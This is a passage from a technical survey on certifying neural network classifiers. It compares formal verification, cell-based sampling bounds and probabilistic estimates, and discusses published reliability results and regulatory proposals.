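| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 21.8% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 9.5% | 4.0% |

Widening the network doubled the undecided share in the first pair but made no difference in the second, so size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The training method seems to matter as much. Networks trained without verification in mind would probably leave many more images undecided.

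Even a small share of undecided attempts can take up most of the running time. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out, using about 35 machine-days. At the same rate, verifying 170,000 cells would include 98 machine-days of attempts that end without a result.

A shorter time limit reduces the time wasted on cells that the verifier fails to settle. Suppose the verifier settles 95% of cells in an average of 2 seconds and times out on the rest after 100 seconds. The total for 170,000 cells is 13.6 days, of which 9.8 are spent on the undecided cells. Lowering the limit to 10 seconds would cut the total to under 5 days, plus the time needed to sample any cells that the verifier no longer settles.

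Starting the verification program also takes time. The competition's tools took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds to start, and α,β-CROWN took 5.6 seconds. Restarting it for each of the 62,500 cells in the unit square would take four days, while Zhao and colleagues sampled all of them in 42 minutes. An assessor should therefore load the network once and check cells in batches. The competition has so far run each problem separately, although its organisers are considering a batch mode.

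### One sampling budget and two bounds

The cells that a verifier leaves undecided still need sampling, and how an assessor combines the results can matter more than the number of draws. Suppose a verifier has proved that cells holding 70% of the operational probability contain no errors. The other 30% is spread evenly over 3,000 cells, so each has a weight of 0.0001. The assessor draws 3,000 inputs from each of these cells, and the network classifies all 9 million correctly.

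One option is to calculate a separate upper bound for each cell. An ordinary 95% bound is about 0.001, but if each of 3,000 bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 150 could be. The assessor can use the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one mistake is no more than the sum of the individual chances. Allowing each cell an error probability of 0.05/3,000 keeps the total at 5%. The bound for each cell becomes

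λ_i ≤ ln(3,000/0.05)/3,000 ≈ 0.0037,

and since these cells hold 30% of the probability, λ is at most 0.3 × 0.0037, or about 1.1 × 10^-3.

This result is valid but very pessimistic, because it allows for every cell to be at its upper limit at the same time. The 9 million draws would then have contained about 33,000 errors, but they contained none.

A joint bound uses that fact. Let n be the number of draws per cell. The probability that all the draws are correct is the product of (1 − λ_i)^n over the sampled cells. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x),

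P(no errors) ≤ exp(−n Σ λ_i).

Now let w be the largest weight of any sampled cell. The verified cells add nothing to λ, so λ is at most w Σ λ_i, which means that Σ λ_i is at least λ/w. Substituting this gives

P(no errors) ≤ exp(−nλ/w).

The right-hand side falls to 0.05 when λ = w ln(1/0.05)/n. If λ were any higher, a clean result would have a probability below 5%, so the 95% upper bound is

λ ≤ w ln(1/0.05)/n.

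With w = 0.0001 and n = 3,000, the bound is 1.0 × 10^-7. This is about 11,000 times lower than before, using the same 9 million draws.

The joint bound applies only to the total. Any single cell could still have a λ_i of 0.001, so an assessor who needs a guarantee for a particular cell has to use that cell's own bound. The calculation also assumes that the weights and labels are correct and that all the draws are independent.

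The approach remains useful when sampling finds a few errors. If one of the 9 million draws had been misclassified, the assessor could have treated the draws as a single sample and calculated an exact limit for one error. The bound on λ would have risen only to 1.6 × 10^-7.

Unequal weights raise the bound more if every cell gets the same number of draws. Suppose one of the 3,000 cells holds 10% of the operational probability and the others share 20%. With 3,000 draws per cell, the largest weight is 0.1 and the bound rises to 10^-4. Allocating draws in proportion to weight gives the heavy cell 3 million of the 9 million draws and returns the bound to 10^-7.

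The assessor can get the same result by choosing a cell at random for each draw, with probability proportional to its weight. This works even when there are more cells than draws. It is the same as sampling from the estimated operational profile and skipping the verified cells.

### When verifying a cell saves time

If the verified cells hold a share v of the operational probability, the number of clean draws needed to show that λ is at most a target T with 95% confidence is

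(1 − v) × ln(1/0.05)/T.

Verification therefore reduces the number of draws only by v, the share of the probability proved error-free, regardless of how many cells that share contains. In the example, v is 70%, so 9 million draws from the unverified cells replace 30 million draws from the whole operational profile.

| Share verified | Draws for a target of 10^-4 | Draws for a target of 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
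| 0 | 30,000 | 3 billion |
| 70% | 9,000 | 900 million |
| 99% | 300 | 30 million |

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the network's speed. Each input takes the label of its cell, so these draws need no new human labels and mainly require computing time. For a rough comparison, Webb and colleagues' small image network handled 4.2 million inputs per second during sampling, and their much larger DenseNet handled about 1,400.

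| Target for λ | Time saved on the small network | Time saved on the DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 0.005 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 10^-9 | 8 minutes | 17 days |

These savings come from verifying 70% of the probability. At a target of 10^-4, verification cannot save more computing time than it uses on either network. Even on the DenseNet, the total saving is less than the 100-second limit for one CIFAR-100 problem.

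At 10^-9, the 17 days saved on DenseNet would be enough to verify about 15,000 cells at 100 seconds each. Verification therefore saves time overall only if fewer than about 15,000 cells contain the 70% of the probability. If each cell takes only 2 seconds, the limit rises to about 750,000 cells. On the small network, the 8 minutes saved would be enough for about five cells at 100 seconds each.

The same calculation shows which cells are worth verifying. Proving a cell of weight w error-free saves w × ln(1/0.05)/T draws, where T is the target, so the proof is worthwhile only if it takes less time than those draws. For the DenseNet, with a target of 10^-9 and 100 seconds per proof, the cell must receive at least one in every 22,000 inputs. If the verifier succeeds on only half of such cells, the required weight doubles. With a target of 10^-4 instead, no cell is worth verifying, because the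 required weight is above 1.

This comparison favors verification, because the sampling speeds date from 2018 and the verifier limits from 2026. If current hardware runs the DenseNet ten times as fast, the saving at 10^-9 falls to less than two days, and the 70% would have to lie in fewer than about 1,500 cells at 100 seconds each. But the comparison covers only computing time, and a proof has the further advantage of not depending on the within-cell distribution.

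The calculation assumes that the draws contain no errors. If λ is 10^-6, 3 billion draws would contain about 3,000 errors, and verification elsewhere could not bring λ down to 10^-9. An assessor would discover this within the first few million draws, so it makes sense to sample briefly before running proofs that take a lot of computation.

### An order of work

These computing requirements suggest running an adversarial attack on each cell first, then a fast incomplete verifier, then sampling, and reserving complete verification for cells with large weights. The competition results support parts of this inferred order, but the competition did not test it on a reliability model.

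An attack is a good first step because a single misclassified input proves that the cell cannot be verified, so there is no need to run the verifier. In the networks tested, more than a third of the correctly classified images had a misclassified input within a pixel change of 8/255. A cell with a counterexample must still be sampled, however, because the counterexample gives almost no information about λ_i.

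The fast verifier then tries to prove the remaining cells error-free with linear bounds alone. One competition entry, SuperSimple, uses only these two steps and ran on a machine without a graphics processor. Its basic attack found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the 1,182 found by the best tool, α,β-CROWN. However, SuperSimple produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

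SuperSimple would probably prove a larger share of ordinary cells than of the competition's problems, since some of the competition's test sets leave out problems that simple linear bounds can prove. But it had 14 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, so an assessor would have to check for false proofs before relying on it.

Next, the assessor samples from all the cells without a proof, including those where the attack found an error, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the joint bound. The count must exclude the attack's counterexamples, because the attack searched for them rather than drawing them at random. If the bound meets the target, the work is finished. If the draws contain too many errors, the classifier has missed the target and further proofs cannot help.

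Complete verification is useful in the remaining case, where the draws contain no misclassifications but reaching the target would take too many more. The assessor can then verify the undecided cells in order of weight, stopping when the next cell has too little weight to justify the time. Several competition tools use a similar progression within a single problem. NNV, for example, starts with a random search for counterexamples, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and uses exact analysis only at the end.

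If the attack and the fast verifier together take 1 second per cell, 170,000 cells would take 47 hours. Giving the 1,000 heaviest undecided cells up to 100 seconds each would add at most 28 hours. The total without sampling would be about three days, compared with up to 197 days if every cell got 100 seconds. The shorter plan loses little if those 1,000 cells contain most of the undecided probability. If the probability is spread evenly over 100,000 undecided cells, the 1,000 cells contain only 1% of it, and the extra 28 hours would save only 1% of the remaining draws.

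## What each kind of result adds to a reliability claim

An assessor who runs these methods over thousands of cells gets proofs for some cells, samples with no misclassifications for others, and perhaps a few estimates without guarantees. A reliability claim has to combine these results into one statement, that λ is at most some number b. How well a result supports that statement depends on what else the assessor has to assume.

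### Four kinds of result

| Result | Methods that produce it | What it implies for a cell | What the assessor must also assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that no error exists | Verifiers | λ_i = 0 | The verifier is sound for the network in use |
| Proven bound on a probability | PV, PROVEN | λ_i ≤ b | The same, and the within-cell distribution is right |
| Confidence bound | Simple sampling, sequential tests | λ_i ≤ b, from a procedure with a stated error rate | The within-cell distribution is right, the draws are independent, and the stopping rule is valid |
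| Estimate without a bound | Multilevel splitting, RoMA | λ_i is probably near some value | The same as for a confidence bound, and the method's own error is small |

All four also depend on the cell's label, and getting from λ_i to λ requires the cell weights.

Some methods give weaker guarantees than their names suggest. BaB-prob is a branch-and-bound verifier, but on images it gives at best a confidence bound, because it uses sampling to find the probabilities of its cases. The last-particle test's stated error probability holds only if the moved samples behave like independent draws. Without evidence that they do, the test's result is an estimate.

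An estimate, however small, cannot support a claim of "at most b", because its error has no known bound. An assessor can still use it to decide which cells deserve more work.

Dong and colleagues build their safety argument from claims, supporting arguments and evidence. They treat every modelling assumption as a side-claim that needs its own justification. This is useful because some assumptions are much harder to justify than others.

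### Testing the assumptions

The correct label for a cell is often the hardest part of the claim to establish. Let q be the probability that an input in use has a true label different from the one recorded for its cell. Each such input may be misclassified but counted as correct, so the true failure probability can exceed the calculated λ by up to q.

An assessor who relies on people to label real inputs needs about 30,000 labels, all of which must match, to show with 95% confidence that q is at most 0.0001. If those inputs come from the operational profile, the assessor can instead run the classifier on them directly. If it classifies them all correctly, this shows that λ is at most 0.0001 with the same confidence, without using cells.

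Cells therefore save human labelling only if something other than sampling supports the labels. For the ACAS Xu networks, engineers specified which outputs are acceptable throughout each region, so the correct answer is known by definition. For images, the labels are supported by the distance between classes, and collecting more data can only lower the estimate of that distance that Zhao and colleagues use.

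Dong and colleagues suggest updating the estimate as labelled data arrives and redrawing the cells if the estimate changes significantly. Both papers also set λ_i to 1 in any cell that contains data points with different labels. This is safe, but it catches only the cells where differently labelled points happen to appear in the data.

Estimating the weights requires data that resemble future use. Zhao and colleagues fit them to the existing dataset and acknowledge that developers often collect training data in balanced proportions, regardless of the mix that occurs in use. If no cell's real weight is more than twice its estimated weight, λ is at most twice the claimed bound. A cell with an estimated weight of almost zero could easily have a real weight more than twice as large.

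Independent samples are easy to generate by computer but harder to obtain from real inputs. A camera approaching a traffic sign may produce dozens of nearly identical frames. Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first becomes large enough to classify, so that successive inputs show different objects. The resulting λ is the probability of failure per object rather than per frame.

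Checking a verifier's proofs with a separate program and running the deployed classifier on inputs from approved cells can partly test the verifier's soundness. Running the classifier can also expose floating-point failures. The remaining assumption is the distribution of inputs within a cell, which matters for every kind of result except a proof that no error exists.

### When real inputs gather on the errors

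In a cell of 784-pixel images with half-width ε, a network might err whenever the average pixel value rises by more than 0.098ε. If inputs are distributed uniformly over the cell, the pixels vary independently and their changes nearly cancel. The average then rises that far only about once in a million draws, so the errors fill about 10^-6 of the cell's volume.

Now suppose the real variation in this cell comes from lighting, which shifts every pixel by the same amount, and that this amount is spread evenly between −ε and ε. The average then rises by more than 0.098ε in 45% of inputs, so the true λ_i is 0.45, about 450,000 times the uniform value.

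| Result obtained under the uniform assumption | Correct for the real inputs? |
|---|---|
| 10,000 clean draws: λ_i ≤ 0.0003 with 95% confidence | No |
| Best possible proven bound: λ_i ≤ 10^-6 | No |
| Accurate splitting estimate: λ_i ≈ 10^-6 | No |
| Verifier's counterexample: the cell contains an error | Yes |

All four results follow from their assumptions. About 99% of samples of 10,000 uniform draws would contain no misclassified points. If the cell has a weight of 0.0001, the assessor would expect it to add 10^-10 to λ, but it actually adds 4.5 × 10^-5.

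If a verifier had proved the cell error-free, λ_i would have been 0 under any lighting. The counterexample is less informative, but it means the assessor cannot treat the cell as error-free.

Sampling could also have exposed the problem, because twenty draws from the lighting distribution would contain about nine errors. An assessor who doubts the uniform assumption can therefore sample a cell under several distributions, such as noise, lighting and blur. If the bound holds for each one, it also holds for any mixture of them, because the mixture's failure probability is a weighted average of theirs. Establishing a bound of 0.001 for ten distributions at once requires about 5,300 draws without an error from each, compared with 3,000 for a single distribution.

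An assessor can also allow for a limited departure from uniformity. If real inputs are nowhere more than ten times as dense as the uniform distribution, λ_i is at most ten times the uniform bound. No such limit holds for lighting changes, because they put all the inputs on a single line through the cell, and a line has no volume.

The data behind the cell weights are unlikely to show this kind of clustering. On the unit square, Zhao and colleagues smoothed their density estimate over a distance of about 0.2, or 50 times the width of a cell, which removes any pattern inside a cell.

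A verified cell has a different weakness, because its misclassification probability of zero does not apply to inputs that shift to other cells. In the earlier example with 3,000 sampled cells, the joint sampling bound put λ at no more than 10^-7. The same draws limit the sum of the λ_i to 0.001. If the system's use changed so that nearly every input fell in one of those sampled cells, λ could be as high as 0.001, even though every proof would still be correct.

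### The case for probabilities

Webb and colleagues argue that for most applications, full verification is "neither necessary nor realistically achievable". Dong and colleagues agree, and illustrate the point by applying three methods to the same image regions: splitting, the verifier ERAN, and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest error.

| Network | Half-width of region | λ_i estimated by splitting | Distance to the error DeepFool found | Verified by ERAN? |
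|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3 | 5.9 × 10^-19 | 0.315 | No |
| MNIST, trained against attacks | 0.3 | 1.9 × 10^-22 | 0.791 | No |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.019 | No |
| CIFAR-10, trained against attacks | 0.1 | 1.9 × 10^-22 | 0.215 | No |

ERAN gives the same result in all four rows, but the estimated probabilities differ by a factor of more than 10^21. An assessor interested in random failures would want to know that the third region is far worse than the others. The tiny estimates have no confidence bounds, but the third region would still be the worst even if they were off by a large amount.

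The tolerable risk comes from outside the classifier. Dong and colleagues start from an accident involving the whole system and use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to work back to a limit for the classifier. For their underwater vehicle, they suggest the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, though they acknowledge that historical data may be lacking.

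Demanding robustness everywhere can also make a classifier less accurate. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, training against attacks raised the CIFAR-10 test error from 8.5% to 16.3%. On the wheeled robot, it lowered the average precision of traffic-sign detection from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large drop can harm reliability. On CIFAR-10, however, estimated reliability improved despite the higher test error. The estimated λ fell from 0.32 to 0.10 because the classifier made far fewer errors on slightly altered images.

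### The case for proof

A low probability of misclassification under random noise gives little assurance if an adversary chooses the input. Splitting returned a positive estimate for all four regions in the table, so it reached misclassified inputs in each. DeepFool found none in three of those regions. An attacker with a better search method than DeepFool could succeed in all four, including the one with an estimated λ_i of 1.9 × 10^-22.

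If an attacker can move any input to any other point in its cell, the attacker's success rate can be as high as the total weight of the unverified cells. For the standard CIFAR-10 network in the earlier verification test, the verifier proved that the network makes no errors on 66.0% of the test images under pixel changes of up to 2/255. The attacker could succeed on at most the other 34.0%, which includes the 16.5% that the network already misclassified without an attack.

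That limit assumes that the attacker has to stay within the cell. An attacker who can submit any image can look for a cell where the network fails. Proofs about small regions therefore need their own assumption about what the attacker can change.

Proof is also attractive when the tolerable risk is extremely small. Showing that λ is at most 10^-9 takes about 3 billion clean draws, which a fast network can process in minutes. It is harder to know that the draws represent real use. If the assumed distribution leaves out a type of input that occurs once in 100 million cases, and the classifier always gets it wrong, λ is at least 10^-8 even if every draw is clean. Such an omission makes no difference within a verified cell.

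Supporters of probability estimates can reply that proofs rarely cover enough of the input space. Proofs alone could support a λ of 10^-9 only if the unverified cells held no more than a billionth of the operational probability. The CIFAR-10 networks in the same test fell far short of that, and many of the unverified images had real errors nearby, which a better verifier could not remove.

Webb and colleagues' 2018 objection that verification cannot handle large networks has weakened. They wrote that the complete methods then available did not extend to common image classifiers with hundreds of inputs, but the 2026 verification competition included far larger image networks. Their point that large networks are rarely free of errors still matters, because a verifier can prove a cell free of errors only if the network makes none there.

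The disagreement is therefore mostly about the application. For random inputs and a target such as 10^-4, sampling is usually enough, and a proof also protects against a wrong assumption about how inputs are distributed within a cell. When an adversary chooses the inputs, only the verified cells support a guarantee. For random inputs and a target near 10^-9, an assessor will probably need both methods, along with unusually strong evidence for the labels and weights.

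### Writing the mixed claim

A claim that uses both methods treats each cell according to the best result available:

- A verified cell counts as 0.
- A sampled cell counts at its confidence bound, or as part of a joint bound.
- A cell that is neither verified nor sampled counts as 1, as does one with conflicting labels.

If a cell contains a counterexample, the assessor can still use its sampling bound. If only part of a cell is verified, the assessor can use one minus the probability of the verified part, provided the distribution within the cell is known. An estimate without a bound does not change the value used for a cell, so if a cell has no other result, its misclassification probability is taken to be 1.

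Write B for the joint bound on what the sampled cells add to λ, and W for the total weight of the cells that count as 1. Then

λ ≤ B + W.

Suppose verified cells hold 70% of the operational probability and sampled cells hold 29.99%, with a joint bound of 10^-7 on their contribution to the misclassification probability. The remaining 0.01% has no result, so all of it must be counted as possible misclassification. The total bound is 10^-7 + 10^-4, or about 1.0 × 10^-4, and almost all of it comes from the cells that were neither verified nor sampled.

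If the assessor takes only 30 draws from those cells, in proportion to their weights, and all are correct, the total bound falls sharply, to about 1.2 × 10^-5. This calculation divides the permitted 5% error equally between the two groups of cells, so the whole claim still has 95% confidence.

The full claim would be that, with 95% confidence over the random draws, λ is at most 1.2 × 10^-5, provided that the cell labels and weights are correct, the verifier is sound for the deployed network, and inputs in the sampled cells follow the stated distribution. If one label in a thousand could be wrong, the assessor has to add 0.001 to the bound. Further proofs and draws would then barely lower the bound until the labels improved.

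*Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar calculation to robots whose controllers learned by trial and error. It divides the robot's possible starting states into small sets and weights each set by how likely the robot is to start in it. The overall failure probability is the weighted sum of the sets' failure probabilities, as λ is a weighted sum over cells.

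For each set, a verifier calculates a region that contains every state the robot could reach at each time step. If this region never touches an unsafe area, such as the wall of a docking cage, the set gets a failure probability of 0. Otherwise it gets 1. The region can include states that the robot would never reach, so some sets with a failure probability of 1 may be safe.

The researchers tested 500 starting states for an underwater robot that docks in a cage, using data from a real water tank. As expected, their method estimated a lower reliability than simple sampling did. With the original version of their verifier, POLAR, the calculated regions grew so quickly that almost every set appeared unsafe. Their improved version gave tighter regions and cut the average computing time in one comparison from 129 to 6.7 seconds.

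The proofs do not remove the uncertainty from testing only 500 starting states. Even if the assessor had drawn the 500 sets at random according to their weights and all had passed, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would still be 0.006. So although each local result is a proof, the overall result is a confidence bound. The method also requires a complete model of the robot and its surroundings, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to apply to larger systems.

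### A published upper bound below the test error

The reliability model's published results show how much the assumptions can matter. As noted earlier, Zhao and colleagues' 97.5% upper bound on λ for the unit square does not match their formula. The table compares the published and recalculated bounds for all three two-dimensional datasets and lists the classifiers' ordinary test errors.

| Dataset | Estimated λ | Published upper bound | Upper bound from the listed variance | Test error |
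|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | 0.0049 | 0.0049 | 0.0088 | 0.0180 |
| First synthetic dataset | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0156 | 0.0800 |
| Second synthetic dataset | 0.0052 | 0.0053 | 0.0080 | 0.0079 |

The variance column probably contains standard deviations. A missing square root is less likely, because a variance of 0.000004 is implausibly large for the unit square. With so much smoothing, the estimated density cannot exceed about 4, so no cell can have a weight above about 0.000064. Under the papers' formula, a variance of 0.000004 would then require the weights of the error-prone cells to have standard deviations more than three times their size, while a standard deviation of 0.000004 requires an uncertainty of only about 1%.

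If that explanation is right, the published bound follows the formula but is still far too narrow. The formula treats the errors in the cell weights as independent, so they largely cancel across thousands of cells. But neighbouring weights come from the same smoothed data and rise or fall together. If the weights of the error-prone cells were all 1% too low, the true λ would be about 0.00005 higher, which is 12 times the listed value of 0.000004. Both papers acknowledge that independence is hard to justify.

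A larger problem is that the test error on the unit square is 0.018, nearly four times the published upper bound on λ. Both papers assume that the dataset follows the operational profile, and if it does, the test error is a direct estimate of λ. The papers do not give the size of the test set, but if it had 500 points, nine would have been misclassified. A λ of 0.0049 would produce nine or more errors in only about one in 1,000 test sets of that size.

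The way Zhao and colleagues label cells is a more likely cause of the gap than their own explanation, that the networks are very robust. They use the network's own predictions to label cells without data, so a group of empty cells where the network is always wrong gets a λ_i of 0.

Smaller cells would make this worse. An empty cell adds to the estimated λ only if the network's decision boundary passes through it. Halving the cell width roughly halves the total area of those cells, so the estimate would fall without any change in the network. An assessor with these results should rely on the test error and treat the published bound as an estimate of how often nearby inputs receive different labels.

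### Standards and a proposal for certification

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) describes three groups of methods but does not set a pass mark. Statistical methods check whether a measured property reaches a chosen target. Formal methods check whether a property can be proved over the conditions of use. Empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement.

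The report advises combining the methods because each measures only part of robustness. It also notes that a statistical test can depend on the model's settings, such as its numerical precision.

Testing a system on random draws can put an upper bound on its failure probability for the distribution that the tester sampled. ISO/IEC warns that tests are unlikely to include enough variation to guarantee a system's performance, which is true of performance on every possible input.

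In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using statistical tests in regulation. They point out that the EU's AI Act requires safety assessments for high-risk systems but does not set an acceptable failure probability. Under their proposal, a public authority would set that probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer would then use RoMA, the fitted-curve method Levy helped create, to test whether the system meets the limit.

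Separating these steps helps because the authority has to state openly how much risk it accepts, and an independent tester can repeat the measurement without access to the network's internal structure. The certificate would cover random disturbances but not deliberate attacks.

The measurement is the weak part of the reliability claim. To certify a whole category, such as images of pedestrians, gRoMA extends RoMA by averaging its results over a random sample of images, then uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin that accounts for which images were drawn. With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, that margin is about 0.015. Reducing it to 10^-9, the limit in Levy and Perl's example of an automatic braking system, would take about 2 × 10^18 images.

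The margin also does not cover errors in RoMA's fitted curves. Levy and Perl cite tests in which RoMA's results were within 1% of exact values on small aircraft networks and within 0.17 percentage points for text with random typing errors. That accuracy is useful for failure probabilities of a few per cent, but 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the proposed limit of 10^-9.

The braking example, which contains no measured results, has two further problems. gRoMA tests only disturbances of images that the network already classifies correctly, so a network that misclassifies 2% of undisturbed images could still receive a certificate. Levy and Perl also compare a failure probability per image with a limit from aviation that applies to each hour of operation. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if each image were a separate chance to fail, the limit per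 image would have to be about 10^-14.

If the scores do not fit a normal curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until they do and stating which conditions remain uncertified. In a mixed claim, an assessor would have to count those conditions as failures or test them another way.

The proposal would still work with a simpler test that needs no fitted curve. An authority could set a limit of 10^-4 on the probability of misclassification for a stated distribution of inputs and require about 46,000 independent draws without an error, which would support the limit with 99% confidence. The authority would still need evidence that the distribution and the labels match real use.
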